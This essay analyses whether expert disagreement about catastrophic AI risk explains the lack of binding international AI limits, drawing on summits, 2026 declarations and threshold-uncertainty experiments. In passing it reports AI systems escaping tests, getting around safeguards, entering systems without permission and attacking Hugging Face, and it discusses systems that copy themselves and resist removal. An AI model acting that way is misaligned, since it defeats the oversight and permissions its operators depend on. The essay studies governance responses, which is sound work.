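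When George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, he cited incomplete science as well as economic objections. American officials have less need to cite scientific uncertainty about AI because they object to global governance in principle.

Expert disagreement could still influence governments in ways that official statements do not reveal. If nearly all AI researchers told voters that a catastrophe was likely, a president might find it harder to refuse a treaty for the sake of growth. When researchers disagree, leaders can ignore them without having to explain why. This effect is plausible, and searching speeches could not rule it out. But it would make disagreement one of several influences on how politically difficult it is to refuse a treaty, which is a weaker claim than that governments are waiting for scientists to agree.

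### Do governments that accept the danger support binding rules?

The Bletchley declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also acknowledged that the most capable AI models are hard to predict because people do not fully understand what they can do. Having accepted both the danger and the uncertainty, governments agreed to study the risks, cooperate and meet again.

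According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one aim of the summits that began at Bletchley was to "build knowledge and consensus around the risks", and another was to work towards international cooperation. That order matches the four-link claim, in which shared understanding comes before limits. The summits produced the International AI Safety Report but have not led to a treaty.

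A group of governments described the danger more urgently in September 2026. Presidents and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and governments to coordinate their standards.

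The leaders were much more cautious on international law. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. They did not propose a treaty or name a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that governments would have to negotiate all the details. The leaders also did not call for slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports, although the heads of several leading AI companies had done so days earlier.

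Most governments that accept the danger have not supported binding international limits, so the prediction fails in its simple form. There are two good replies to this.

One explanation is that these governments may want limits but see no point in proposing them. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the September list of signatories. Most of the countries on it have no frontier AI company, so a treaty among them would restrict very little. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his signature by saying that the risks cross borders and that governments still had to find practical ways to involve more countries. A small state that thinks this way might reasonably ask for an institution first and limits later.

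The other reply is that governments can accept that catastrophe is possible without agreeing on how likely it is. A minister can sign a declaration that mentions potential catastrophe and privately think the chance is one in a million. This is true, and it is a reason to give declarations less weight. But a government's acceptance of the danger has to be judged by something other than its willingness to sign a treaty. If only states that accept limits count as convinced, the claim that disagreement held governments back is true by definition.

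Britain is a useful case because its leaders have said they believe in the danger and could have passed a law without anyone else's agreement. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Chatham House, the government instead focused on attracting American investment and staying close to American business rules. In September 2026 the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. British ministers had more evidence about AI in 2026 than Sunak had in 2023, but investment and relations with Washington seem to have mattered more.

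### Have governments moved as the assessments became firmer?

The table sets the main international meetings beside the scientific assessments that governments had when they met.

| Meeting | Newest assessment | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None yet | That AI might do catastrophic harm, and that they would study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim safety report | To identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe |
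| Paris, February 2025 | First full safety report | A broad statement on inclusive AI, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second full safety report | Voluntary cooperation on access, growth and trustworthy AI |
| Geneva, July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Nothing binding, since the meeting was a dialogue |
| Paris, November 2026 | UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident | Voluntary commitments on testing, incident reports and shutdown |

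Governments moved away from limits between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, while the evidence of dangerous capabilities grew. Seoul came closest to a limit because it addressed thresholds, points at which a government could require a company to stop. Transformer's *Leaked*, a report on a draft of the 2025 Paris statement, criticized the draft for building on none of the commitments from the earlier summits. eTrade for all observed that the statement ended the focus on long-term risks and gave more space to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. The governments that met in Paris had received Bengio's first full report only weeks before.

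AI100, a long-running Stanford University project that reviews AI's effects on society, reached a similar judgement in November 2026. According to Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian news report that relies on a Japanese newspaper, AI100 found that the talks since 2023 had brought no progress and that their declarations were not legally binding. It noted that the discussion had shifted from safety to economic benefits, and criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a race they had to win.

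These years are a weaker test than the climate negotiations, for two reasons. American voters changed their government in between, and Trump's administration would probably have opposed global rules whatever the reports contained. The assessments also became firmer only on some questions. Bengio and his colleagues found more evidence of what AI systems could do, but still reported that opinion varied greatly on the likelihood of losing control. A defender of the four-link claim could therefore argue that governments never received the agreement they needed. Their retreat is harder to explain this way, since experts did not disagree more in 2025 than in 2023.

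### What happened in autumn 2026?

The warnings became much sharper in the second half of 2026. The UN panel published its preliminary report in July, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, told governments that they could "no longer say we did not know", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. In September Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats to the world, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

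Amodei also suggested that states might begin with narrow agreements every government could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. States have prohibited all biological weapons since the 1970s, so this ban would add little to what they had already promised. He also wanted common standards for testing models. Neither proposal would limit the capabilities of the systems AI companies build.

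Governments did respond, but with voluntary or consultative measures. After Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on the technology. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Five days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The headlines of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describe the accord as "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

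The most detailed text came from a meeting that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted on 9 November. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories declare that the risks of the most advanced models are "inherently global" and that no state, company or organisation can manage them alone. They commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the remaining commitments:

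- Developers will disclose their models' known risks and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training.
- Participants will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks.
- Everyone will share warnings of serious incidents, and will consider "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

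Signatories also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each country still decides how strict those standards are. Libnanews (2026) reported that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said after the meeting that states might monitor models in different ways. It also found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the commitments lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

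The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Macron said afterwards that the participants had reached "a shared understanding of the situation" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). If he was right, the governments that signed had the common view of the danger that is missing according to the four-link claim, yet they accepted no binding limit. But he may have meant only that everyone was worried. The text the governments signed contains no estimate of the risk and no agreed level at which it would become unacceptable.

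A few months is too short a time to test the claim fairly. States took 28 months to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, and 27 months to get from the Ozone Trends Panel's findings to the phase-out. By early December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Even governments that decided in September to seek a treaty would probably not have finished one by then.

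Governments have taken small steps in the direction that the four-link claim predicts. Britain and France, which were not among the first signatories in September, joined the Paris call in November. The Trump administration, which had rejected global governance outright, agreed to exchange information with China and asked American companies to accept outside auditors. But the September signatories mentioned the recent incidents before the warnings of scientists and executives, and experts had not become more united about the probability of a catastrophe. The incidents probably had more influence than any growth in agreement.

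That would fit the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed governments but did them very little harm.

### Why have autonomous weapons moved no faster?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Some armies already use such weapons, so experts do not need to forecast whether they will be used. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves for the last 500 metres to a target, and that semi-autonomous drones have carried out some of the strikes on civilians in Sudan. If uncertainty about the danger were the main obstacle to limits on AI, states should have found it easier to restrict these weapons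 than to restrict systems that might one day escape human control.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to open negotiations. The parties instead agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord, which might or might not be binding. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* explains that they decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for weakening the text.

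The comparison with autonomous weapons suggests that clearer evidence of harm would not have been enough to produce a treaty on catastrophic AI risk. The countries that make autonomous weapons want to keep them, and they can block a ban because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons makes decisions by consensus. But the consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because states banned blinding laser weapons under the same rule in 1995, when armies had little to lose by giving them up.

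But autonomous weapons differ from advanced AI in ways that limit the lesson. Governments buy these weapons to use against enemies, whereas no government wants to lose control of its own AI. Two rivals could both gain from a rule against systems that neither can control, even if neither would give up a useful weapon. Experts and diplomats also disagree about autonomous weapons, including how much human involvement the law should require and how predictably the weapons behave. Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, noted when introducing a November 2026 interview on the subject that the diplomacy of military AI differs from that of AI in general. The comparison is useful evidence that an undisputed danger does not necessarily lead to quick agreement, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if experts agreed on loss of control.

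### Binding rules that governments did adopt

The European Union adopted binding rules on advanced AI in 2024, when experts were at least as divided as they are now. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The lawmakers' explanation of these duties mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. They had no agreed estimate of how likely loss of control was, and they used computing power as a rough measure of danger.

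Eight of the countries that signed the September 2026 call are EU members, so they already apply the AI Act. The prediction that governments which accept the risk will support binding rules is partly right for these eight.

However, the AI Act is not a treaty between rival powers. EU governments had already given common institutions the power to make law, and they can adopt most laws by a large majority rather than unanimously. The Act also regulates how developers manage risk without setting an upper limit on what they may build. The strongest resistance came from France and Germany, which weakened the rules for general-purpose models. Chatham House reports that they cited competitiveness, not doubts about the science.

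The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, is a true treaty, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The parties must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with them. Negotiators made agreement easier by exempting national security and letting each state decide how to apply the duties to private companies. Experts can also document many of the harms the convention covers, such as discrimination by automated systems, so it is weaker evidence of how governments respond to a danger that is still a forecast.

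The two cases show that expert disagreement does not prevent governments from making binding rules about AI. The AI Act is the stronger case because it addresses catastrophic risks directly. But both sets of rules leave states free to build military AI, and neither required the United States and China to trust each other.

### Do governments themselves see different dangers?

Governments may lack a shared view of AI's risks for reasons unrelated to experts. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, described these reasons to Goldberg. In his summary, governments may agree that AI is risky, but their perceptions of the risks "diverge sharply", especially between richer and poorer countries.

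Dwan, now at the UN Foundation, said Western governments and campaigners first treated AI mainly as a question of human rights, while many developing countries wanted to discuss access, skills and economic growth. When negotiators raised AI safety during the talks on the compact, some developing countries suspected it was a way to keep the technology from them. She compared their suspicion to attitudes towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while all other members give them up. A cap on computing power could have a similar effect if it came into force after American and Chinese companies had already built their systems.

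The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, supports her account. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes it as a discussion of the risks from the widening technology gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, told UN News (2026) that AI "could be a great equalizer" for many countries. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, emphasised that some countries still lack basic connectivity. Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity* reports that representatives at another UN debate warned of growing inequality, and that the speakers there included delegates from Guyana, Somalia and Sierra Leone.

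These governments could accept every finding of the UN panel and still rank the dangers differently. A country without electricity for data centres will certainly lose if it misses out on AI, but only might lose if someone else's system escapes control. More agreement among scientists about loss of control would not change that. Dwan's account therefore supports the third link in the claim, because governments do lack a common view of the danger. But it undermines the second, because expert disagreement is not the main reason they lack one.

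Bengio would partly disagree. In interviews that Global Issues published just before the dialogue, he said he wanted more governments to understand scenarios for AI's future, which implies that some are uninformed and might change their minds. The UN panel's organisers had similar hopes. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), a record of a meeting about the panel, describes the panel's purpose as giving political talks a shared foundation of evidence. The differences between governments have also narrowed. Dwan sees a new consensus that states need to discuss safety and risk management. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, which asked governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and Sierra Leone signed the Paris call.

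The gap between rich and poor countries also cannot explain why the two leading powers have not agreed on limits. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures, while the United States opposed a global regulator. Those positions differ on who should govern AI, but they do not show that Chinese officials think a catastrophe is more likely than American officials do.

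### When is uncertainty a reason, and when is it a pretext?

Other obstacles could have prevented a treaty even if all experts had agreed. The two leading powers each fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage, and Chatham House thinks this rivalry has stalled talks on global governance. Companies and governments also expect enormous profits and growth from AI. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' investment at $527 billion for 2026. And states have no accepted way to check that a rival is complying because, in Chatham House's view, China cannot let outsiders inspect its models and training.

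Chatham House nevertheless includes a version of the four-link claim among its explanations. It argues that international agreements cannot go ahead without shared basic assessments of risk, and that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence. It blames this disagreement on declining trust in science and the media as well as on the difficulty of studying AI. If that is correct, greater agreement among experts would not help unless governments still believed them.

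With so many obstacles, an official can easily cite uncertainty when the real objection is cost. One sign that the doubt is sincere is that the official tries to get more evidence. Sunak did this in 2023, when his government founded an institute to test AI models and supported Bengio's report. Newsom asked experts for a study and signed a law after they delivered it. Sunak's successors have had the evidence for some time and have not passed the law they promised, so uncertainty is no longer a convincing explanation for British inaction.

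Economists also disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring, yet Trump speaks as if it were settled that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A government that acts on an optimistic forecast but demands proof of a pessimistic one is applying two standards. This can be fair, because private investors bear much of the loss if growth disappoints, while a limit imposes costs on everyone from the day it takes effect.

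The strongest indication of whether scientific doubt holds a government back is which measures it refuses. A government unsure whether AI will become dangerous could reasonably reject a permanent cap on computing power, which would be expensive if the danger never appeared. But it would have little reason to reject independent tests, incident reports or a scientific panel, because those would reduce the doubt. The United States voted against the UN's panel, but it agreed to share information with China about incidents and asked American companies to accept outside auditors. It seems willing to learn more about the danger as long as no international body is in charge, which suggests that its main objection is to international control rather than the state of the science.

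## Can states bind themselves while the danger is uncertain?

Even if governments agreed on who should make the rules for AI, they would not know how much restraint was enough. Economists who study climate treaties have found that this kind of uncertainty can prevent cooperation even among parties that all accept the danger and want to avoid it. But uncertainty about the future may also make states more willing to agree, because none of them knows whether it will gain or lose from a rule.

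### Why a known threshold makes a treaty easier

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, asked in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) whether fear of a disaster could hold a climate treaty together. Most environmental agreements suffer from free riding. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does better by not cutting, whatever other countries do. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because every country would be better off if all of them made cuts.

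A catastrophe with a known threshold changes this. Suppose countries know that disaster will strike unless they cut emissions by 600 units in total, and all but one are doing their share. The last country now has a selfish reason to act, because if it holds back, it will suffer the disaster with everyone else. It would still do nothing if it expected the others to do nothing, because its effort would be wasted. But countries no longer have to force each other to make cuts. Each only needs to be confident that the others will, which makes this a coordination problem, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on.

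A treaty can supply that confidence. Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players had €40 each. Together they had to pay in €120, or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. If all six signed a treaty to pay €20 each and one then quit, the other five could reduce their total to €84, which would leave the quitter just willing to pay the missing €36. The quitter would end up with €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept as a member, so nobody would quit. In the actual experiment, only five of ten groups raised the money. Barrett thinks the others almost certainly failed because the players were not allowed to communicate.

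### What changes when nobody knows the threshold

Threshold uncertainty means not knowing at what point a danger becomes a catastrophe. For example, the geological record suggests that the polar ice sheets collapse at some carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million, but it does not show where in that range. For AI, nobody knows what combination of ability and independence would let a system escape human control permanently.

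Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg simplified his model to test it on people. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R. Once the group's total effort is inside that range, each further unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. A state that would lose X in a catastrophe therefore gains X/R from each unit it adds. Each unit also gives the state a benefit b, such as slightly slower warming, that it would receive even if there were no catastrophe to avoid. If a unit costs c, a self-interested state supplies it only if X/R + b is at least c.

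In the experiment X was 15, b was 0.05 and c was 1, and there were ten players.

| Width of the range (R) | Value of one more unit to the player who pays for it | Value to all ten players | Does a self-interested player pay 1 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 2.00 | No |
| 20 | 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 | 8.00 | No |
| 10 | 1.50 + 0.05 = 1.55 | 15.50 | Yes, if the others do their share |

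With a range of 100, a unit that costs 1 is worth 2.00 to the group but only 0.20 to the player who buys it. All ten players would be better off if everyone bought more, but each would lose by buying more alone. With a range of 10, the same unit is worth 1.55 to the buyer, so the threat of catastrophe is enough to make each player contribute. The incentive changes when the range, R, equals X/(c − b), which is about 15.8.

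States can therefore agree on the danger, agree that a limit would benefit them all, and still break it. Cooperation is even harder in Barrett's original model, in which each further cut costs more than the last. In his example with 20 identical countries, a treaty can coordinate them if the threshold is exactly 600 and each would lose at least 421 in a catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss must be at least 8,703 before self-interest leads them to eliminate the risk. Eliminating it is worthwhile for the countries as a group once the loss reaches 55.

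Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect in the model. If states know where the threshold is but not whether crossing it would cause a loss of 10 or 20, they can plan for the average. This assumes that states judge an uncertain loss by its average size.

### Testing the model on students

The first experiment appears in Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15, partly from a separate fund so that nobody left in debt. The instructions did not mention the climate.

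Before buying chips, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged how many they would each buy, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined its value after everyone had bought their chips.

When players knew the threshold was 150, each player's fair share was 15 chips, and buying that share left each player with €12.50. A player who bought only the ten cheap chips while the others bought 15 caused the group to fail and finished with €2.25. When players knew only that the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200, the group had to buy all 200 chips to be safe, which left each player with €10. A player who bought only the cheap chips while the others bought all of theirs could expect €18, because this saved €10 and raised the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points. If all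 ten players did this, they would all finish with nothing.

For the 2014 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg tested three narrower ranges with 300 more students and reused two sets of results from 2012. Each version had ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that escaped the loss for certain | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
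| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, and all ten groups in that version succeeded. Uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous once the range exceeded the width the model predicts. In the 145–155 version, six groups still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the next two versions, no group reached even the bottom of its range.

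Players facing the widest range proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but then bought about half as many chips. Only 29 per cent of them proposed 200 chips, the best target for the group when the loss was fixed, because they thought a lower target would be more credible and more likely to persuade others. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where governments set a target of two degrees and then pledged too little to meet it.

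The model's one error was predicting that self-interested players facing the wider ranges would buy no chips. Most bought some, usually the cheap ones. They were more generous than the theory assumes, but still didn't contribute enough to protect themselves.

### What if the evidence improves midway?

Governments would still be receiving evidence about AI after they began to negotiate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a situation closer to this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played for ten rounds and could see what everyone had paid so far. Each player began with $40 and stood to lose 90 per cent of what remained if the group paid in too little.

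Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132. To compare the groups fairly, Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many had paid in at least $120 by the end. Nine of ten groups did so when they knew the threshold from the start, and three of ten when they never learned more. Learning that the range was $84–156 raised this to four of ten, and learning that it was $108–132 raised it to seven.

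The narrow warning clearly increased payments in the second half. But with only ten groups in each version, the difference between three successes and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups that received the narrow warning paid in the $132 needed to be completely safe. Better evidence halfway through probably helps, but only if it is very precise, and even then it may not be enough.

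The uncertain groups also cooperated much more than the theory predicts. They paid in about $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for them collectively, whereas self-interest alone would have produced about $11. Repeated play may explain some of this, because players could see whether the others were keeping their word. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research showing that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none. If that applies to governments, persuading them that a threshold exists is useful even if nobody can say where it is.

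### How well do student groups stand in for states?

The experiments can show that a certain kind of uncertainty creates a bad incentive, but not how often governments would overcome it. The players were students risking €15, whereas a government would be deciding whether to hold back its most valuable industry. The students were equals, had no history of conflict and answered to nobody. Real negotiators can meet for years, offer each other money and punish those who cheat.

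The players also faced the same uncertainty, because the instructions told all of them that a loss was coming, how large it might be, and that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Governments have no such instructions for AI, and even the odds are unknown. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies found groups did worse when they did not know the probabilities of different thresholds, while others found no significant effect.

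States, like AI experts, also disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to avoid at all. Uncertainty about damage proved harmless in the experiment, but there the average loss stayed at €15 for everyone. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips, but one player thinks there is only a probability p that the €15 loss is real. Buying a fair share leaves that player with €12.50, while buying nothing leaves them with €17.75 minus an expected loss of 15p. They will buy their share only if p is at least 0.35. A single player with a lower estimate can cause the group to miss the threshold unless the others make up the shortfall.

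Differences in belief can block cooperation even when the threshold is certain, which gives some theoretical support to the third link in the claim about AI. But the probability needed to justify contributing depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €1,500, the doubter would contribute at any probability above 0.35 per cent. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone therefore does not need to think it likely in order to favour a limit, unless the limit would be extremely expensive.

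The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected benefit of preventing an extreme climate catastrophe could be infinite. Barrett replies that if it were, each country should act at once without waiting for the others. No government has stopped its own AI companies on these grounds. Governments may not think the expected loss is that large, or they may think that stopping alone would do little good because a rival could cause the same disaster.

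The second possibility points to another difference between AI and the model, in which every unit of effort counts equally, whoever supplies it. With AI, one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the least cautious participant could matter more than the total effort. Economists call benefits that depend heavily on the smallest contributions weaker-link public goods. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) argues that an alliance or treaty can help provide these goods by sending signals that let each state adjust its actions to the others'. That makes agreement possible in principle, but a treaty that left out one major AI power would protect its members much less than a climate treaty with the same gap.

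### The veil of uncertainty

The political scientist Oran Young expected some kinds of uncertainty to help negotiators. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he described treaty-making as a search for terms that every party can accept. According to *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), a veil of uncertainty exists when states find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. The idea comes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan and resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. States do know their current place, but they may not know how a rule will affect them in twenty years.

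Suppose two states have an equal chance of taking the lead in some military use of AI, and the leader will gain 10 while the other will lose 20. While the outcome is open, each expects to lose 5 on average, so both would accept a ban. Once one is clearly ahead, it refuses the ban because it would have to give up its gain of 10.

Earlier environmental negotiations fit this reasoning. Brazil knew a forest treaty would restrict it, and Britain knew a sulphur treaty would be expensive because it burned so much coal. Monitoring that traced British sulphur abroad gave Britain's neighbours a reason to want limits, but it also showed British ministers how much of the benefit would go to other countries. More research can make agreement harder if it shows states exactly which of them would bear the burden.

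Young and Barrett can both be right, because Barrett's model concerns uncertainty about where a catastrophe begins, whereas Young's argument concerns uncertainty about who would gain or lose from the rules. States would probably agree most easily if they knew a good deal about where the catastrophe begins but little about who would gain or lose. Barrett's claim has more direct support, since Young used his model to interpret past negotiations only in what he called a preliminary way.

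Governments currently seem fairly sure whom a limit on AI would hurt. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, and if he believes this, he thinks he knows who would lose from a limit. Some poorer countries are equally sure that a cap would leave them behind. But a lead in a fast-moving technology can disappear, and governments know much less about who will be ahead in 2040 than about who is ahead now. They would therefore be more likely to accept a rule that took effect only at some future level of capability than one that immediately stopped particular American companies. Such a rule would also be easier to agree on before anyone knew which company would reach that level first.

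### Should limits wait for better evidence?

Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should inform policy, and that policy should in turn produce more evidence. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release, require the largest companies to disclose their safety practices, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. In an earlier essay, several of them suggested deciding in advance which policies should follow from which findings, such as proof that a model has a particular dangerous ability.

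They worry that governments will otherwise regulate on the basis of hype. A rule aimed at an imaginary danger uses up money and political attention that could have gone to a real one, and it may be hard to repeal. But evidence can include well-founded predictions and simulations as well as damage that has already occurred. The expert report that California's governor commissioned after his veto, which Bommasani helped write, takes this broader view.

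Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this line of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable but object to requiring too much of it before governments act. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, because researchers can more easily document harms that are simple to measure and have happened before, and because companies decide much of what outsiders see. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Casper and his co-authors add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

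That history shows that people can demand evidence as a tactic, but it does not show that anyone who does so is insincere. Tobacco companies were also disputing harms that researchers had already measured in large numbers of smokers, whereas no comparable data exist for a permanent loss of control over AI. The argument about what goes unmeasured is more persuasive because it holds even if everyone is honest.

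The two groups recommend many of the same things. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation, including registering models, obtaining independent risk assessments and reporting incidents. Most of these would produce information instead of restricting development. Neither paper argues for an international cap. The groups disagree mainly about who should bear the burden when the evidence is incomplete.

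Requiring the same standard of proof for every measure would be a mistake. A cap on development needs a stronger justification than an incident-reporting requirement, which a government can easily repeal. But a loss of control could be permanent, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for measures that might prevent it.

The time it takes to make a treaty is another reason to start early. A parliament can wait for evidence and then pass a law within months, but states usually need years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. Barrett warns that early signs of a climate tipping point may come so late that avoiding it is very expensive or no longer possible. If clear evidence of danger from AI appears only shortly before a catastrophe, governments that waited until then to negotiate would not have time to conclude a treaty.

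### Requiring consensus on safety

The Statement on Superintelligence would instead make a ban the default while scientists remain uncertain about safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published it in October 2025, and Hinton, Bengio and many others signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

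Under the Statement's rule, disagreement among scientists keeps the ban in place, which is the opposite of its effect in the four-link claim. If governments instead wait for scientists to agree that superintelligence is dangerous, companies can keep working on it for as long as Hinton and LeCun disagree.

Governments already treat some other risky products this way. A drug company must show a new medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, and regulators do not have to prove it is harmful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews treaty proposals by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who similarly want AI developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

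The comparison with medicines is limited because a company can test a drug on a few volunteers, whereas a superintelligent system might be dangerous the first time anyone ran it. Researchers could learn something from weaker systems, but some people would always doubt that the results carried over, so the ban might never end. Supporters may accept that, but opponents would reply that a permanent ban would also harm people if superintelligence could have cured their diseases.

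The Statement is also too short to serve as a treaty. It does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, how many dissenters would rule one out, or how an inspector could recognise superintelligence under construction. Governments would also have to adopt the ban while experts are still divided. The Statement makes scientific agreement a condition for resuming development, so states would need some other reason to stop.

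### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention, like the one states signed in Vienna before the Montreal Protocol, requires the least initial agreement. States could begin by sharing information, supporting joint assessments and meeting regularly. Researchers including Duncan Cass-Beggs have proposed a framework convention for AI, with a joint international laboratory for systems above a tolerable level of risk and a ban on systems whose risk is unacceptable.

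This design suits states that are uncertain about the danger, but it does not guarantee binding limits. The ozone convention led to binding cuts after 30 months, the European air pollution convention after six years, and the climate convention after five, though only for developed countries. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double at least four times in 30 months, so a new treaty for each advance would always arrive late.

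Negotiators can avoid part of this delay by making the limits adjustable. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the cuts on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party without new ratification. A similar rule would let the parties to an AI treaty adjust its limits as the evidence changes. But it could also bind the United States and China to limits they had voted against, which neither seems likely to accept on a matter of national security.

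### Limits triggered by tests

States could instead agree now on what they will do if a test finds a specified ability, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal. This design could appeal to governments that disagree about how likely the danger is, because they would not have to settle that disagreement first. A sceptical government expects the test never to find that ability, so it expects the promise to restrict it little. A worried government gets its limit if it turns out to be right.

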